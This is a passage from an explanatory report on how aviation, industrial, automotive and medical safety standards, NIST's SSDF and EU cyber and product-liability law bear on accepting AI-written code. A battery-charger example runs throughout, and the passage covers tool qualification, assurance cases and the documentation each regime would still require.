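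A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

None of the three tests would catch a charger that stops just above 45 °C instead of at 45 °C, or one that relies on readings from a dead sensor. To catch such faults, DO-178C separately requires tests at the boundaries of each requirement and tests with abnormal inputs. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DO-178C requires a defined coding standard, so a firm also has to analyze AI-written code against that standard.

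### When a firm has to qualify a tool

Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for the job a firm gives it. As *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains, a firm needs it when it intends to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying that output. The companion document DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Applied to AI, the rules would work roughly like this:

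| How the firm uses the AI | Does the firm have to qualify it? |
|---|---|
| An agent writes code, and the firm carries out every required check on that code | No |
| An agent writes code, and the firm skips checks because it trusts the agent | Yes, at TQL-1 for Level A software |
| An AI reviewer comments on code that an independent person also reviews in full | No |
| An AI reviewer replaces that person | Yes, at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 for Levels A and B if the firm also skips other checks because of its verdict |

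In the first case, the agent may make any number of mistakes, because the firm checks its code as it would a person's. The firm saves only the time spent writing code, usually a small part of such a project. In the second case, an error could go straight into the aircraft, so TQL-1 requires nearly the same evidence about how the tool was developed as Level A requires for flight software. It is hard to see how anyone could produce this evidence for a large language model, which has no written requirement behind each of its billions of parameters.

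TQL-5 is much less demanding. The firm only has to state what the tool must do and show that the tool does it in the firm's own setting. Even this would be difficult to show for an AI reviewer like Dautovi and Wu's, whose verdicts often changed when it was rerun. The firm would also have to reassess the reviewer each time its model changed.

Simple tools can need qualification too. Bashi AI's merge script merged four changes that hadn't passed the required check. Under DO-330, a firm relying on such a script would first have to show that it blocks a change when the check has failed.

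Another approach is to trust the tool that checks the code rather than the agent that writes it. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes that an engineer write the specification and that formal tools verify the AI's code against it. A supplement to DO-178C gives credit for such proofs, though they complement testing and don't replace it. For the charger, the engineer would still have to think of the dead sensor when writing the specification.

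### Three other safety standards

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and grades risk by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the highest). ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and grades risk by automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D (the highest). IEC 62304 covers medical-device software and has three classes. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury.

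| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The assessor is a separate person at SIL 1 and a separate organization at SIL 4 | At ASIL D, the assessor is outside the developing department's management and release authority | No graded scale, though other medical-device rules add some independence |
| Coverage | Measures get stricter with the level, with MC/DC highly recommended at SIL 4 | The same pattern, with MC/DC highly recommended at ASIL D | No set percentage or measure |
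| Review | Formal inspection, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Walk-through at ASIL A, formal inspection highly recommended from ASIL B | The maker verifies code against its own criteria in classes B and C, and the detailed design in class C |

In the first two standards, a firm that leaves out a "highly recommended" method is expected to justify the choice. Their rules on tools are also similar. ISO 26262, for example, does not require a firm to qualify a tool if the firm can show that it is very likely to prevent or detect the tool's errors.

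ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, one kind of assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and records the reasons for doubt. For the charger, the claim might be that it stops before the battery overheats, even if the sensor fails. The evidence might be a new rule that charging stops after three seconds without a reading, and a test of that rule. A reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For instance, the sensor might get stuck reporting 25 °C. The software would keep receiving valid readings, so the three-second rule would never apply.

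Writing the argument down doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for such problems. The British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case. The public inquiry found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Language models can now write a fluent argument for almost anything, so a document that reads well is even weaker evidence than it was then. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using models to review assurance cases, which could help find gaps, but shared blind spots could again be a problem.

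### NIST's framework for ordinary software

For software whose failure can't kill anyone, the most useful reference is probably the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards institute. The latest final version is 1.1, from February 2022, according to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, last updated in April 2026. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026.

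Three of the framework's practices bear directly on acceptance, as set out by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, the draft:

- PW.2 is a review of the design by qualified people who weren't involved in it, by automated processes, or by both.
- PW.7 is a review of the source code by people, an analysis of it by tools, or both.
- PW.8 is testing of the running program, with a record of the problems found and the recommended fixes.

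A firm that merges whatever passes its regression tests has done part of PW.8. The draft's examples for that practice also include testing how security features fail, feeding the program unusual inputs, and adding a test for each reported vulnerability. A firm that follows PW.7, a separate practice, needs to examine the code as well as run it. But it may leave this to tools, and an AI reviewer could presumably count as one, so the SSDF doesn't support the claim that a person must read every change. The draft suggests that developers review their own code to "complement (not replace)" review by other people or tools, and the same rule seems sensible for agents.

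The SSDF covers only security, so a firm could follow every practice and still release a returns page that counts the 30 days from the wrong date. The framework is also voluntary for private firms, although a customer may require it by contract. NIST describes it as a starting point rather than a checklist and tells firms to weigh cost and feasibility when choosing practices.

Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, argues in *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* that the framework assumes predictable tools, human-scale volumes of code and developers who can be trained. The point about volume is fair, since a firm can't meet PW.7 by assigning reviewers more code than they have time to read. But the framework's practices describe outcomes, so most of them apply to an agent's code without rewording.

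### What standards bodies have said about AI-written code

Much of the recent work by standards bodies concerns AI inside a product, such as a neural network that helps to land an aircraft, rather than AI that writes ordinary code. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has put the third issue of its AI concept paper out for comment. The draft extends EASA's guidance to more AI techniques and more autonomous systems. NIST's finished supplement to the SSDF, SP 800-218A, is about developing AI models securely.

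Rules for AI as a development tool are still being written. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools among EASA's lines of work for 2024 to 2027. Until such rules are final, a firm that builds aircraft software has to apply the existing ones to its agents and discuss any unusual use with the regulator early.

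EASA has been clearer about human oversight. In a September 2026 discussion paper, it warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and called for a workable role with training, responsibility and the ability to override the system. The paper is about AI in aviation generally, but the warning also applies to a code reviewer who approves thirty changes in a morning.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

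The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A charger with a phone app would be covered. The online shop's website probably wouldn't be covered on its own, but an app its customers install might be.

The act is already law, but most of it doesn't apply yet:

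| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| July 27, 2026 | The European Commission publishes its first guidance |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| October 30, 2027 | More of the technical standards are due |
| December 11, 2027 | The remaining requirements apply, including security assessments of new products |

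The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline leaves only six weeks between the last batch of standards and the date the Act applies in full, so firms will have to begin work before they have all the details.

The reporting duty applies now. A manufacturer has 24 hours to give a first warning after it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It can meet this deadline only if it can quickly find out which versions contain the faulty code. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty also covers old products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but doesn't require anyone to search them for faults.

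From December 2027, a manufacturer will also need a cybersecurity risk assessment, technical documentation, and a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The documentation includes test results, but a firm with only a passing test run would lack most of what is required, and the run would be relevant only if some of its tests concerned security. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* points out that the manufacturer remains responsible for the product's security when an agent wrote the code.

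Products on the market before that date generally fall under the full requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Agents make it easier to make such a modification by accident. If an agent adds remote control to an old charger and the firm merges the change because the tests pass, it may have brought the charger under the full requirements without anyone considering it. A risk tier for changes that add a connection or a new use would prevent this oversight.

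### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act sets out manufacturers' obligations, while the Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product harms someone. The revised directive became EU law on December 8, 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It will cover products that reach the market after that date. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many states were behind schedule and that national differences were already appearing, even though the directive leaves little room for them.

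According to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*, software of every kind falls under strict product liability for the first time. Strict liability means the injured person doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2026) adds that claims can cover psychological harm, property damage of any amount, and lost or corrupted data. The law firm Reed Smith warns that a missing security update can be a defect and that a manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

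A passing test run is therefore a weak defense. If the charger sets fire to a kitchen, a court will ask whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and passing many tests doesn't prove that it was. In most countries, the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But engineers have known for decades that sensors fail, so not having tested for a failed sensor wouldn't support that argument.

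The rules on evidence matter as much. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to disclosure and new presumptions in favor of the injured person. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't. The court can also presume a defect when a case is so technically complex that the claimant would struggle to prove one. To rebut the presumption, the manufacturer needs evidence, such as a requirement, a record of who considered the failed sensor, and a test of that case. Those records could also hurt its defense if they showed that somebody had raised the problem and the firm had released the charger anyway.

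The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) doesn't cover purely financial losses. A customer whom the shop charges twice for shipping would normally rely on contract or consumer law, and the directive leaves such claims under national law in place.

### Whether such standards are too slow and costly

An engineer at the online shop could reasonably object that none of this suits ordinary software. If producing the full evidence took one working day per change, the shop's 240 weekly changes would occupy 48 engineers full-time, three times the sixteen in the earlier example. Aircraft requirements also stay fixed for years, whereas the shop changes its discount whenever sales are slow. The standards are slow to change as well. DO-178C is about 15 years old, while the leading AI models are replaced within months.

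The objection is right that applying a whole standard can be excessive. The risk of a misplaced button doesn't justify meeting 71 objectives, and DO-178C requires none for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The objection is weaker on speed. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* describes teams working in short cycles under DO-178C, so a firm following the standard doesn't have to save all its checks for the end.

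A firm can also adopt individual elements of a standard where they are worth the time. If it takes ten minutes to write down the requirement for a change and link it to a test, doing so for the shop's 60 riskiest changes each week would take ten hours. Testing a two-condition rule with three tests takes minutes, and showing once a month that CI blocks a failing change takes even less time.

However, some elements lose most of their value when used alone. MC/DC is informative in aviation because the tests come from requirements. If the charger's agent reads the code and writes the three tests itself, it will achieve full MC/DC and still miss the dead sensor. Similarly, code can follow every coding rule and still use readings from a dead sensor. If a firm can borrow only one element, it should probably be a written requirement from somebody other than the agent, because the tests, the coverage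 measurement and the review all depend on it. Borrowing elements of a standard doesn't entitle the firm to claim compliance with it.

### What the charger would still need

The same charger software could end up in several kinds of product. After the agent's change has passed its tests, the remaining work would depend on where the charger is used:

| Regime | Where it would apply | What the firm would still need |
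|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A | An airliner | A requirement for missing readings, reviewed by the safety assessors; tests of that requirement, including a permanent failure; MC/DC; independent checks of the code and tests |
| IEC 61508 | A factory robot | An analysis of what the change affects, new verification of those parts, and an assessment as independent as the SIL requires |
| ISO 26262 | An electric car | The same kind of analysis, a code inspection, an updated safety case, and a reason to think the checks would catch the agent's mistakes |
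| IEC 62304, class C | A ventilator | An updated risk analysis, and verification of the design and code against written criteria |
| SSDF | Any product whose maker adopts it | A review or analysis of the code for vulnerabilities, and security tests, for example of whether the phone app can send false temperatures |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A connected charger sold in the EU | From December 2027, an updated risk assessment and technical documentation; already, a way to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours |
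| Product Liability Directive | A charger sold to consumers in the EU | No particular document before release, but evidence that would stand up in court after a fire |

The four safety standards would probably expose the dead sensor, because each requires somebody to consider how the change could cause harm. The SSDF and the Cyber Resilience Act might not, since a sensor that fails by itself isn't an attack. A firm that sells an ordinary connected charger could therefore comply with both and still release the fault. Other EU product-safety rules also cover the charger, but the liability directive would apply only after somebody had been hurt or had lost property.
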